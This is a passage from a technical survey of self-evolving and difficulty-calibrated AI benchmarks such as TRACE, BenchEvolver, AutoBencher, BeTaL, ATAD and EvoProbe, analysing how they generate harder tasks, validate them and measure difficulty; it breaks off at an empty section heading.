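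GPT-4 can change a number in the duck problem and recalculate the answer, because the problem contains everything a solver needs. Agent tasks are harder to edit because they depend on websites, files and programs that the editor doesn't control. *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou et al., 2025) describes two typical failures. Changing one keyword in a web search task may leave it with no answer. Asking an agent to book three flights instead of one makes the task longer, but most of the extra work is repetition.

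Even with self-contained questions, a fixed list of edits can add the wrong kind of difficulty. *EvolMathEval* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds unrelated equations, misleading hints or irrelevant stories to maths problems, and also chains two problems together. The system reduced accuracy on public datasets by 48% on average. Of the problem features measured, the share of text containing no mathematics had the strongest correlation with low accuracy, while problems with more equations and variables tended to be easier. The correlations are modest, but they suggest that distraction made these problems hard more than the mathematics did.

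### TRACE explores first and writes the question last

TRACE, built by Guo, Zhou and colleagues, uses agents that explore instead of a list of edits. Its seed tasks come from a set of 165 questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. To answer them, an agent has to browse the web, read files and run calculations. TRACE divides the work among a proposer, an executor and a validator, three agents that all run on Qwen3-Coder-480B.

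The proposer starts by looking for the seed task's bottleneck, the step where a solver is most likely to fail. Its instructions list ways to make a bottleneck harder, such as requiring the solver to reconcile at least three sources that disagree, follow a chain of at least six dependent steps, or read numbers off a scanned chart. The instructions also list changes that don't count, such as adding sources that all repeat the same fact. The proposer then explores the topic with real tools and writes several proposals.

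One seed question in the paper asks what Taylor Swift's debut album is called. The proposer looks beyond the answer and finds the music video for "Teardrops on My Guitar", a single from that album. The video suggests new steps, such as identifying the actor in it and following his career.

To turn these proposals into a solution, the executor follows the original solution path, adopts a proposal where one fits, and continues from there with web searches and code. It skips proposals that don't work out, and records its reasoning, action and result at every step. In the example, it identifies the actor as Tyler Hilton, finds that he starred in the series *One Tree Hill*, and then turns to his own music.

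The executor writes the new question only at this point. The solver must name the debut studio album of the male lead in a music video for a song from Swift's first album, who also starred in a long-running TV series that premiered in 2003. The question doesn't name the song, the actor or the series, because the executor's instructions require the solver to find the information and work out the path alone. The answer must also be a single value that a program can check by comparing text.

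The validator then repeats every recorded tool call and checks that the real output supports what the executor wrote down. Small differences in format or rounding are acceptable, but a 42 recorded as 43 is not. Next, it audits the whole solution, checking that each step follows from the last, that the question is complete, and that the answer is unique. It must also identify the old and new bottlenecks and cite evidence from the recorded solution that the task has become harder.

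Finally, another model, Qwen3-235B, attempts the task with the same tools but without seeing the recorded solution. If it reliably succeeds within its budget, TRACE rejects the task or sends it back for more changes. In the first round, this step removed 21 of the 64 tasks from GAIA's middle difficulty level.

These checks cover different faults. Replaying the recorded path confirms that it leads to the recorded answer, which GPT-4's review of its own arithmetic could not do. But the replay can't confirm that the question has only one answer. If another video from Swift's first album also had a male lead who fitted the description, every step would still succeed. The audit is supposed to catch such ambiguity, but it relies on a model's judgement. The blind solver doesn't help, because it fails on ambiguous tasks as well as hard ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people did not review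 all the generated tasks.

The judgement that a task has become harder can also be wrong. One seed task is a riddle about a machine that holds three balls at a time from a row of 100. It repeatedly ejects one ball at random, and another may roll away. The player wins if the machine ejects the chosen ball, and the best choice is ball 3. In the evolved version, the balls carry the Fibonacci numbers, and the player scores the number on the chosen ball if the machine ejects it. Only the first three balls are available, and they carry 1, 1 and 2. The paper calls this version harder because the player must weigh value against probability. But the three balls' chances of ejection are 1/3, 5/9 and 17/27, so the ball with the highest number is also the most likely to be ejected, and an agent can get the right answer by simply picking the highest number.

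### Harder, but less able to separate models

Guo and colleagues ran TRACE for two rounds and tested four models, all with the same agent software and a limit of 100 turns per task. The table shows Pass@1 in percent, and the last row shows the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Original GAIA | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 45.5 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.8 | 24.7 | 18.8 |
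| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1 | 15.1 | 13.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 25.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| Gap between best and worst | 20.0 | 10.9 | 5.8 |

Every model's score fell in both rounds, so TRACE produced tasks that these models fail more often. But the gap between the best and worst model also shrank, from 20 points to about 6. Some shrinkage is expected because scores near zero leave little room for differences, but the relative gap shrank too. The best model scored 1.8 times as high as the worst on the original tasks, 1.7 times as high in round 1, and 1.4 times as high in round 2.

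The evolved sets are also small. The reported fractions are consistent with 73 tasks in round 1 and 69 in round 2, although the paper's appendix gives final sizes of 123 and 73. If round 2 had 69 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 13 and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 9. That four-task gap is no larger than the sampling error, so round 2 scores don't reliably separate the best model from the worst. The original GAIA did separate them, with a 20-point gap that is almost four times the sampling error.

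TRACE made easy GAIA tasks much harder, but there is no sign that it did the same to hard ones. GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels, and each evolved task keeps the level of its seed. On Level 1, the easiest, the average success rate of the four models fell from 48% on the original tasks to 22.5% in round 1 and 12% in round 2. On Level 3, it was 15% on the original tasks, 12.5% in round 1 and 16% in round 2. By round 2, tasks evolved from Level 1 seeds had the lowest success rate of the three levels.

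The blind solver may explain this levelling. It removes any task it can solve, so a task from an easy seed has to become about as hard as one from a difficult seed to be kept. But the Level 3 figures are rough, because that level has only about ten tasks in round 1 and eight in round 2. GPT-5-Mini's Level 3 score appears to double, from 19.2% to 37.5%, but 37.5% is only three tasks out of eight.

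Guo and colleagues evolved GAIA because, they report, the best agents already scored above 90% on it. However, the four models they tested scored only between 25.5% and 45.5% on the original tasks, so their experiment doesn't show whether TRACE can distinguish between agents that already score near the maximum.

To separate models, a generator needs to make the steps on which they differ harder. TRACE's proposer guesses the bottleneck from a task and its solution, whereas EvoProbe measures it by dividing each security task into four phases and scoring them separately. In the first round, the eight models averaged 89.1% of the points for reconnaissance, the initial study of the target, but only 41.6% for the last phase, retrieving the secret text that proves a successful attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6-Terra both scored 91.7% on reconnaissance, but 27.1% and 76.7%, respectively, on exploiting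 the weakness they had found. Adding exploitation work might therefore help separate these two models, while adding reconnaissance would do little.

### Whether longer outputs prove real difficulty

Scores on TRACE's tasks could fall because the tasks are harder or because they are faulty, so *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* also measures how much text the models produced. GPT-5-Mini's average output grew from 2,865 tokens to 4,898 in round 1 and 6,276 in round 2. Kimi K2's grew from 3,390 to 6,609 and then 8,455. The paper takes longer outputs and lower scores together as a sign that the tasks are harder and not just noisier.

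But a faulty task can also make outputs longer. An agent may keep searching until it runs out of turns because the page it needs no longer exists or because the question is ambiguous. Longer outputs show that the models did more work, but not that the tasks could be solved.

The paper's other experiment gives another reason for doubt. Guo and colleagues ran TRACE on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, and averaged each model's results over ten runs. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the average number of output tokens in brackets.

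| Model | Original AIME | Round 2 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.7 (16,891) | 49.3 (14,853) | 39.3 (21,093) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.0 (9,913) | 62.3 (10,557) | 53.3 (15,140) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94.0 (19,265) | 90.3 (21,809) | 71.7 (27,283) |

In round 2, the smallest model's accuracy fell by 7.3 points while its average output became about 2,000 tokens shorter. Judged by output length alone, the new problems would seem easier for this model. The other two models produced longer outputs on the same problems. By round 4, all three produced longer outputs, so length and difficulty may well be related, but too loosely for length to certify a set of tasks. A stronger test would compare output lengths on tasks that people had confirmed as sound with those on tasks known to be broken.

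The AIME results also show that models' scores can fall without moving closer together. The gap between the best and worst model was 37 points at the start, 41 in round 2 and 32 in round 4. Here the strongest model began at 94%, near the maximum, so its score had plenty of room to fall.

### BenchEvolver changes the solution

*BenchEvolver* (2026) applies the solution-first idea to programming problems, where a computer can run the solution. Its main seed problems come from LiveCodeBench, on which leading models now exceed 90% on average and 99% on the easy problems. Each seed has a statement, a reference solution and hidden tests. A language model first rewrites the reference solution so that the new problem needs a different algorithm than the original.

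In one seed task, the solver gets a list of numbers and must count the lists that have the same differences between neighbours and stay within given limits at each position. Every such list is the original with a constant added to each number. Each position allows a range of constants, and the answer is the number of constants that fall in every range. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with limits of 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, the constant can be 0 or 1, so the answer is 2.

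BenchEvolver replaced subtraction with exclusive or (XOR), an operation that compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. This small change breaks the old method of overlapping simple ranges, because the valid values of x may no longer be consecutive. If x + 1 must lie between 1 and 2, x can be 0 or 1, but if x XOR 1 must lie between 1 and 2, x can be 0 or 3. The solver has to build the answer one binary digit at a time instead.

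Once the new solution exists, the model writes a problem statement to match it. BenchEvolver instructs the model to treat the code as the truth, not to hint at the algorithm, and to spell out any rule for choosing between equally good answers. Another step generates a program that creates test inputs of several sizes. BenchEvolver then runs the new reference solution on these inputs and stores the outputs as the correct answers.

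The statement and the solution may still describe different problems. To check for this, BenchEvolver compares outputs from three independent sources on the example inputs. The first is the reference solution. The second is a brute-force program, which a model writes from the statement alone and which tries every possibility. The third is a model that reads only the statement and works out the outputs without running any code. If all three agree, the task passes. If the second and third agree with each other but not with the reference solution, the statement probably doesn't match the code. The system attempts up to three repairs before dropping the task.

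The brute-force program also runs on the hidden tests but is often too slow to finish on large inputs. BenchEvolver doesn't count this against the task, so the answers to the largest tests may depend on the reference solution alone. The programs are also less independent than they look if the same model writes all of them, since it may misread the task statement in the same way each time.

BenchEvolver then measures a task's difficulty by having a panel of target models attempt it. It has two panels, a cheaper one with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash and a stronger one with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model makes four attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if the program passes every hidden test. BenchEvolver assigns tasks to difficulty levels by pass rate and keeps a task only if it is at least one level harder than its seed. It also filters out tasks whose difficulty comes from ambiguous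 wording, unnatural special cases or misleading formats.

An accepted task becomes the parent of the next attempt. One lineage began with finding the largest value that occurs only once in a list. The next version requires finding this value in many sections of the list, and the one after that requires finding it along paths through a tree.

A memory for each seed guides these attempts by recording which changes succeeded, which failed and why, and what mistakes the panel made. A shared memory lists the ideas that worked for other seeds. A new task that reuses one of those ideas must be harder by a larger margin to be accepted, which keeps the generator from applying one trick to every problem.

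### What the order of work contributes

To test the design, the researchers ran two reduced versions of BenchEvolver on 65 seeds from LiveCodeBench. One had no memory, and the other wrote the problem before the solution. The full version and both reduced versions used GPT-5.4-mini as the generator. Claude Code, a coding agent, running Opus 4.7, then judged whether the accepted tasks were valid.

| Version | Seeds with an accepted task | Tasks judged valid |
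|---|---|---|
| Full system | 45 of 65 | 97.7% |
| Without memory | 37 of 65 | 86.2% |
| Problem written first | 29 of 65 | 79.3% |

The full system gave usable results for more seeds than the problem-first version and made fewer faulty tasks. About one in five accepted tasks from the problem-first version was invalid, compared with one in 43 from the full system. According to *BenchEvolver*, all candidates went through the witness comparison before the panel saw them. If so, many faulty tasks from the problem-first version passed that check, so the check can't make up for a weak generation method.

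The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking because they come from a single model's verdicts, and that model may have missed faults. If it missed half of them in every version, the true rates of invalid tasks would be about 5% and 41%, and the full system would still be far ahead. The judge and the generator come from different companies, which reduces the risk of self-bias, but the samples are small. If each of the 29 successful seeds in the problem-first version had produced one task, a validity rate of 79.3% would mean that six tasks were invalid.

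Removing the memory alone lowered validity by 11.5 points, so writing the solution first is not the only thing that raises validity. The researchers ran these comparisons with only one generator. The full system's validity on the same 65 seeds was lower with other generators, at 93.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89.9% with Gemini 3 Flash. The benefit of writing the solution first could be larger or smaller for those models.

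BenchEvolver's evolved tasks separated models better than its seed tasks did, unlike TRACE's. On 43 hard seeds, eight models scored between 74.4% and 97.1%, a gap of about 23 points. On the 55 tasks evolved from those seeds, which are part of a new benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, the gap was about 41 points. The seeds were chosen because strong models already solved them, so the models' scores had little room to differ. Self-evolving benchmarks are meant for this situation, which TRACE's GAIA experiment didn't test.

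### Scientific code without a brute-force check

BenchEvolver also evolves tasks from SciCode, a benchmark of programming problems from scientific research. In one seed task, the solver writes a function that simulates a swinging pendulum step by step. The evolved task reverses the problem by giving the solver a few observations of a system's motion and requiring the starting state and physical constants that best explain them. The solver still has to simulate the motion, but must now do so repeatedly while searching for the right values.

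A brute-force program can't check tasks of this kind because there is no finite list of possible answers to try, so BenchEvolver uses a weaker test. A model gets up to three attempts to solve the task from the statement alone, and its best attempt must pass at least half of the hidden tests. If it doesn't, the system revises the statement and repeats the test.

Because the threshold is one half, a faulty statement can pass even if no attempt satisfies all the tests. For example, it may omit a convention that some tests assume. The researchers present this check as a way to find gaps in the statement, not as proof that the science is right. They also note that a model that wrote both the reference solution and the attempts may miss the same numerical problems in each.

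| Generator | Target panel | Seeds with an accepted task | Tasks judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Cheaper | 24 of 27 | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Cheaper | 26 of 27 | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cheaper | 8 of 27 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stronger | 17 of 28 | 88.9% |

Pass rates fell substantially here too. Judged validity was lower than on LiveCodeBench for three of the four generators and higher for Gemini 3 Flash. The lower validity is consistent with the weaker check, but there are few seeds, and all come from 15 larger problems. The choice of generator mattered far more for the yield, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded with fewer than a third of the seeds and Gemini 3 Flash with nearly all of them.

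### Question first or solution first

If a model writes the question first, it can start from something a person might want to know, so the question is likely to be natural. But the question may have no answer, or the model may fail to find it. *AutoGym* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier systems that generate environments for agents. Its generator starts with a blueprint that fixes the valid solutions and the criteria for checking them, then builds the environment.

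If a system creates the solution before the problem statement, the problem has at least one solution, and the stored answer is what that solution produces. Any error is then likely to be in the statement, which may leave out a condition or allow a second answer. Such errors are easier to find than a wrong answer to a question nobody has solved, because the system can compare the statement with the solution. BenchEvolver's witnesses work this way. TRACE has no equivalent step, because it replays the solution but doesn't derive the answer again from the question.

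Working from the solution also helps a model write tasks that it can't solve, much as multiplying two large primes is easier than recovering them from their product. TRACE's executor can move from a song to an actor to his album one link at a time, while the solver has to find the chain from a vague description. The generator may need a further advantage if the task involves making something. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) describes a benchmark of 255 tasks in desktop applications, for which an authoring agent has to produce a finished example. For the 3D program Blender, the authoring agent may use a programming library that handles shapes directly, while the tested agent has to work through Blender itself. The paper argues that without such an advantage, the tasks would tend to stay within the tested agents' abilities.

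Whether task writers start with a story or with tools also affects how varied the tasks are. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that writers who start with a story use only a narrow range of tool combinations. Their system, TASTE, extends τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents handle airline, retail and telecom requests. TASTE starts with sequences of tools, such as looking up a customer, searching for a flight and changing a booking. A simple statistical model learns which tools plausibly follow one another from a language model's verdicts on thousands of candidate sequences. TASTE then picks sequences that differ from each other and has a language model invent a customer, a request and database records for each. The new tasks contain more than twice as many distinct tool combinations as the originals.

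TASTE makes these tasks harder in a separate step. It makes the simulated customer vaguer and less cooperative, and adds misleading records to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the original benchmark, depending on the domain and the simulated customer, and between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new one.

Before that step, TASTE checks whether each task is solvable, using a method that TRACE doesn't. An agent attempts the task with hints, which are the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some details removed. The agent can't replay the solution from these hints, but it is much more likely to succeed than an agent without them. *Agent-World* (2026), another system that builds the tool calls first, gives no such hints and keeps a task only if an agent reaches a consistent answer in at least two of five runs.

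Agent-World's rule is almost the reverse of TRACE's blind solver, which removes the tasks that an agent can solve. Agent-World's rule removes many broken tasks but also sound ones that are too hard for its agent, while TRACE's rule keeps the hard tasks along with the broken ones. Hints make it possible to test solvability and difficulty separately. If an agent solves a task with hints but fails it without them, the task is probably hard and not broken, unless its statement omits something that only the hints reveal. Keren and colleagues reduce this risk by masking details in the hints, so that the agent has to get them from the customer.

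## Steering difficulty by measured model performance

Fixed settings, such as the number of decoys, predict difficulty only roughly, so developers who want a benchmark of a chosen difficulty have to run a model on the tasks and adjust the generator if the tasks turn out too easy or too hard.

### Difficulty as a control problem

The developer chooses a target pass rate, ρ, for a particular model. The generator makes a batch of tasks, the model attempts them, and the developer compares the measured pass rate, ρ̂, with the target. The next batch should be harder if ρ̂ is above ρ and easier if it is below. This repeats until |ρ̂ − ρ| is small or the budget runs out.

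Moderate difficulty targets are useful because a task that every model passes, or every model fails, can't show which models are better. But many systems, including TRACE, only raise difficulty and set no upper limit.

Measurement error limits how well a generator can adjust task difficulty based on a model's pass rate. If a model attempts n tasks once each and its true pass rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a pass rate of 50%, that is 16 percentage points for 10 tasks, 9 for 30 and 3 for 250. With small batches, the generator will therefore often adjust difficulty in response to noise. Using more tasks reduces this error, but broken tasks also lower the pass rate, so a generator that receives only pass rates can't distinguish them from hard tasks and may produce more of them to reach a low target.

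### AutoBencher's search for difficult topics

An early system of this kind searched for difficult topics. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, expressed what they wanted from a benchmark as a formula and had GPT-4 look for topics that maximised it. Let v be the list of several models' accuracies on questions about one topic, and let v̂ be the accuracies that a linear regression predicts from their results on older benchmarks. Then

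Difficulty = 1 − max(v)

Separability = mean of |v − mean(v)|

Novelty = 1 − rank correlation between v and v̂

J = Novelty + β₁ × Difficulty + β₂ × Separability

The search maximises J among topics that matter to people. For knowledge questions, this means the topic's Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. Li and colleagues set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 10 to put the three terms on similar scales.

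If three models score 60%, 50% and 40% on a topic, difficulty is 0.4 and separability is about 0.067, or 0.67 after weighting. If older benchmarks predict the same ranking, novelty is 0 and J is 1.07, but if they predict the reverse, novelty is 2 and J is 3.07. A surprising ranking can therefore add more to J than difficulty does.

In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 proposed five topics and wrote 50 questions on each suitable one, using sources that the tested models couldn't see, such as Wikipedia articles. One model answered the questions, and GPT-4's next prompt listed all earlier topics with that model's accuracy on each. Calculating novelty and separability requires results from every model, so the program calculated J only at the end. GPT-4 then wrote a larger set of questions on the winning topic.

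Accuracy feedback made the questions clearly harder. Difficulty in history was 0.103 for existing human-written datasets, 0.257 for AutoBencher without the feedback, and 0.440 with it. In economics, the figures were 0.056, 0.206 and 0.321. However, the models' scores did not always spread out more. In maths, separability fell from 0.178 to 0.122. Human reviewers found errors in about 5% of the questions.

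AutoBencher found one such topic in Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on existing economics datasets but 16th on this topic. Some surprises like this will be due to chance. With 50 questions, each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, enough to reorder models of similar ability. The search also picks the best of up to 40 topics, which makes it more likely to select a chance result. The larger final dataset offers a check, because a real difference between models should persist in it.

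### BeTaL aims for a chosen pass rate

AutoBencher makes questions as hard as it can. BeTaL, which Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Automating Benchmark Design*, aims for a pass rate that the developer chooses. It needs a generator with adjustable parameters and a way to compute correct answers. A language model, the designer, sets the parameters:

1. The designer receives a description of the environment, the parameters it can change and the target pass rate. After the first round, it also receives a summary of its earlier settings and their results.
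2. It proposes a value for each parameter, and a program corrects any that are outside the allowed range.
3. A simulator uses these values to generate a small set of tasks with answers.
4. The target model attempts the tasks.
5. The program calculates the gap between the measured and target pass rates and adds the result to the summary.

After ten rounds, the program returns the settings that gave the smallest gap, which may come from any round.

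Dsouza and colleagues tested BeTaL in three environments. In the arithmetic environment, the agent has to find the operations that turn one number into another. For example, it can turn 3 into 36 by adding 3 to itself and squaring the result. The designer controls the length of the sequence, the available operations, and the type and range of the starting numbers. In the spatial environment, particles sit on a square board, both can move and turn, and the model must work out where everything ends up. The designer controls the board's width and the number and types of movements. The third environment generates requests for the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents. Its parameters include the number of actions, passengers and bags, and whether connecting flights are allowed.

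GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 took turns as the designer, and o4-mini was always the target model. The targets were pass rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The researchers compared BeTaL with three other methods that also tried ten settings:

- Random search with replay uses no designer. Half the time it picks random settings, and otherwise it slightly alters earlier settings that came within 10 points of the target.
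- In "ten proposals, tested", the designer suggests ten settings without feedback, and o4-mini tries a few tasks from each.
- In "ten proposals, predicted", a small statistical model trained on 100 earlier results estimates the gaps instead.

The table shows the average gap in percentage points when o4-mini attempted fresh tasks made with the chosen settings.

| Method | Arithmetic | Spatial | Airline |
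|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with replay | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| Ten proposals, tested (GPT-5) | 11.7 | 30.3 | 20.8 |
| Ten proposals, predicted (GPT-5) | 22.2 | 31.2 | 16.7 |
| BeTaL (GPT-5) | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| BeTaL (Claude Opus 4.1) | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| BeTaL (Grok 4) | 8.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |

BeTaL came closer to the target than every alternative in all nine combinations of designer and environment. Dsouza and colleagues describe this as a two- to fourfold improvement, but the improvement over random search with replay was smaller. That method is cheaper because it needs no designer, and its gaps were only about 1.5 to 1.6 times as large as those of BeTaL with GPT-5. The results are also quite uncertain because each experiment had only three repeats. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's airline gap runs from about 3 to 23 points.

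The benefit comes more from the feedback than from the designer's own judgement. When GPT-5 chose the settings from a single prompt, without feedback, it missed the target by an average of 45.3 points in the spatial environment, compared with 25.4 points for random settings.

### Why BeTaL missed its targets

BeTaL's gaps usually grew when o4-mini moved from the search tasks to fresh ones. With GPT-5 as the designer, the airline gap rose from 5.3 to 13.2 points and the spatial gap from 0.4 to 5.3. Such increases are expected when a setting is chosen because it had the smallest of ten noisy gaps. Each airline setting got only 30 tasks during the search. If a setting's true pass rate is 60%, the model still has about an 8% chance of solving exactly 15 of 30, which would match a 50% target exactly. Measuring the chosen settings again on fresh tasks exposes this error, so a developer should report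 only the gap on fresh tasks.

The fresh sets were also small, with 75 arithmetic, 500 spatial and 50 airline tasks. Even if the settings had exactly the right difficulty, chance alone would make scores miss the four targets by an average of about 4 points in arithmetic, 1.5 in spatial and 5 in airline. Opus's airline gap of 7.7 points is therefore not far above the smallest gap the experiment could reliably detect. Chance matters less in the spatial environment, so a gap of 5 points there is mostly not due to chance.

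The generator may also be unable to reach some targets. In the spatial and airline environments, the largest gaps were at the 90% target, perhaps because o4-mini still failed too many tasks at the easiest settings. In the arithmetic environment, the largest gap was at the 25% target, because some tasks have trivial solutions. For example, subtracting a number from itself gives 0 regardless of the earlier steps, so a longer sequence containing this step is not necessarily harder.

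Good parameters matter as much as a good designer. Dsouza and colleagues had Opus 4.1 invent parameters for the airline environment, such as how cooperative the customer is. The gap between target and measured performance was as small as 1.1 points at the 50% target, but it reached 24.4 points at the easier targets, compared with 15.6 for the human-designed parameters.

A benchmark tuned on one model won't have the same pass rate for another. The airline tasks were about as hard for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash as for o4-mini, but in the other two environments the pass rates differed more. The order of the difficulty levels generally stayed the same.

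### When there are no parameters to adjust

Most agent tasks don't come from a generator with numerical settings. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) measured how well agents control difficulty when they write whole tasks themselves. The benchmark is about training data, but the calibration problem is the same. An agent gets an existing task and the records of six attempts at it by a target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It then has 45 minutes to write a new task. The target model attempts the new task six times, and the difficulty is acceptable if one to four attempts succeed.

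Five agents each had 48 chances to write a task, and only 14.6% to 25.0% of their tasks had an acceptable difficulty. When Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its number of usable tasks rose from about 9 to about 29 out of 48, judging by the reported costs. Luo and colleagues explain that an agent can learn a draft's pass rate only by running the target model on it, and the extra time allowed more of these trials. The cost per usable task stayed at about $12.

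A narrow difficulty target can also encourage copying, because the easiest way to match a task's pass rate is to change the task very little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was both the target model and one of the five models that wrote tasks, produced the most tasks of acceptable difficulty (12), but only five of them passed a check for defects. These defects include reusing the original problem with new names and numbers. A benchmark that controls only difficulty may therefore fill up with near-copies, which offer little protection against contamination.

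Six attempts also give only a coarse measure of difficulty. A task that the target model solves 90% of the time still has an 11% chance of four or fewer successes, so a few tasks that are far too easy will be accepted.

*EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well simulated agents coordinate when they know different things, adjusts the mix of example tasks shown to the generator between those that a panel of three models failed and those that it passed. Showing more failed tasks should lead the generator to write harder ones. As these join the pool, later examples become harder even if the proportions stay the same. The proportion of failed examples is easy to adjust, but it does not specify a target pass rate, so developers still have to measure its effect on difficulty.

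### ATAD raises difficulty until a model fails

Some systems adjust difficulty one question at a time. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon et al., 2026) presents ATAD, a protocol in which language models act as a teacher that writes a question, an orchestrator that checks it, and a student that tries to answer it. In the main experiments, the same model plays all three roles.

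The questions are about flaws in short texts, such as an off-topic sentence, a contradiction, an unclear pronoun or a sudden change of style. The teacher starts with an easy question and revises it if the orchestrator finds a problem. Once the question passes this check, the student attempts it. If the student answers incorrectly, the process ends and the question joins the benchmark. Otherwise, the orchestrator reads the student's explanation and advises the teacher on how to make the question harder. The new version goes through the same check before the student tries again.

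In one example, the student has to find the odd sentence in a paragraph about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. The odd sentence is about photosynthesis, so it is easy to spot. In a harder version, the odd sentence is about social conformity, which is also a psychology topic.

If the student keeps succeeding until the limit on attempts, or the teacher can't produce a harder question that passes the check, the process ends and the last valid question still goes into the benchmark. This rule may explain why some models did well on questions meant to be too hard for them. The table shows accuracy in percent, with averages over the 12 models tested.

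| Model in all three roles | Average on first versions | Average on final versions | Its own score on final versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.2 | 60.9 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4 | 52.3 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.3 | 45.5 | 51.4 |

Every model scored lower on the final versions, regardless of which model had written them. Yoa and colleagues report an average drop of 37.3 percentage points, but their detailed results show an average drop of 28 points, a relative decline of 36%.

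GPT-4o still answered 72.4% of its own final questions correctly. If nearly all of them had been accepted because it consistently failed them, its score would be close to zero. Either the process often ended without a failure, or many failures were one-off errors. Both are possible because one wrong answer is enough to accept a question.

The lower scores may also be partly due to faulty questions. One of the seven question types asks whether the sentences in a paragraph are in a coherent order. The answer is true or false, so guessing should be right about half the time. Yet 11 of the 12 models scored between 10.75% and 31.75% on this type. To score so far below chance, the models must often have given the same answer, and it must have differed from the stored one. The models may be making the same mistakes, or many of the stored answers may be wrong.

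When a loop measures difficulty by model accuracy, bad questions can look hard. Removing the orchestrator, which checks the questions, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 72.4% to 68.3%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved only 56% of the unchecked questions, compared with 90% of the checked ones. The orchestrator helps, although its instructions for checking harder versions are to "be lenient" and accept minor imperfections.

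Yoa and colleagues also compared difficulty levels within the same lines of questions. In the set generated by GPT-4o, average accuracy was 83.9% on "easy" questions, 83.3% on "hard", 80.7% on "extreme" and 70.9% on "impossible". The labels only rank the questions by difficulty, since the models solved most of the "impossible" ones. Selection may explain part of the last drop, because the analysis included only lines that reached the final level, and a line normally continues only if the student answers the current question correctly. This favours easier questions at every level except the last.

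### EvoProbe feeds back where agents got stuck

A generator can use a pass rate to decide whether to make tasks harder, but not how. In EvoProbe, Guo and colleagues give the generator more detailed feedback. Each task has four to six scored steps, worth ten points in total and spread over the four phases of an attack. After the first round, a program calculated how often agents scored in each phase, what share of the available points they got when they did, and where failed attempts stopped.

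In one category, agents scored points in the first phase in 97% of the attempts analysed, but in the second phase in only 64%. When they scored in a phase, they got nearly all of its points, so the main obstacle was moving from the first phase to the second, which a pass rate would not have shown.

The eight models also read records of the attempts and voted on the cause of each failure. They attributed 42% of 183 failures to poor planning, 32% to faulty reasoning and 22% to problems carrying out an attack after identifying the right target. GPT-5.6-Terra then summarised which strategies had and had not worked. For example, agents had relied on untested assumptions about how a service worked, so one second-round task required them to work out a rule from sample data before continuing.

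Guo and colleagues kept 66 of 169 candidate tasks, but that share is a poor measure of how many candidates were sound, because a quota set the number kept. Each round had places for one task per generator in each of six categories, which gave 48 tasks from eight generators in the first round and 18 from three in the second. When several candidates for the same place passed validation, human reviewers chose between them.

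To test the effect of the feedback, Guo and colleagues compared the 18 second-round tasks with the 18 first-round tasks from the same three generators. The same eight models attempted each task three times, with the same software and limits. Their mean score fell from 4.07 in the first round to 3.59 out of 10 in the second, and the number of model-task pairs that succeeded on all three attempts (Pass^3) fell from 15 to 9 out of 144.

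### What 18 tasks per round can show

All eight models had lower mean scores in the second round. They all attempted the same 18 tasks in each round, so a second set that was harder by chance would tend to lower every model's score. The eight declines are therefore weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

If the average score per task has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two sets of 18 tasks has a standard error of about 0.67 points, which is larger than the observed drop of 0.48. Each round would need about 140 tasks for a drop of this size to be twice its standard error. The real variation between tasks may be smaller or larger, but 18 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

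Results for individual models are mixed too. Pass^3 fell for only five of the eight models, and GPT-5.5's rose from 11.11% to 16.67%, or from two tasks to three, while its mean score barely changed, from 5.02 to 4.98. Pass@3 rose for GPT-5.5, Qwen-3.7-Plus and Claude Sonnet 5.

The choice of generators somewhat strengthens the evidence that the feedback worked. Guo and colleagues picked the three models whose first-round tasks had been hardest, with mean scores of 3.23, 3.97 and 4.20, compared with 6.37 for the next-hardest generator. Each mean covers only six tasks, so some of the difficulty was probably luck. Without feedback, the same generators' next tasks would probably have been slightly easier, but they were harder. The effect of luck is probably small, because the gap between 4.20 and 6.37 is wide.

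The drop could also reflect chance or the reviewers' choices. A control set of 18 new tasks, written by the same three generators without feedback, would have shown what the feedback contributed. Reporting the second round's phase scores would also show whether tasks became harder at the stages the feedback had identified.

### Adjusting difficulty in both directions

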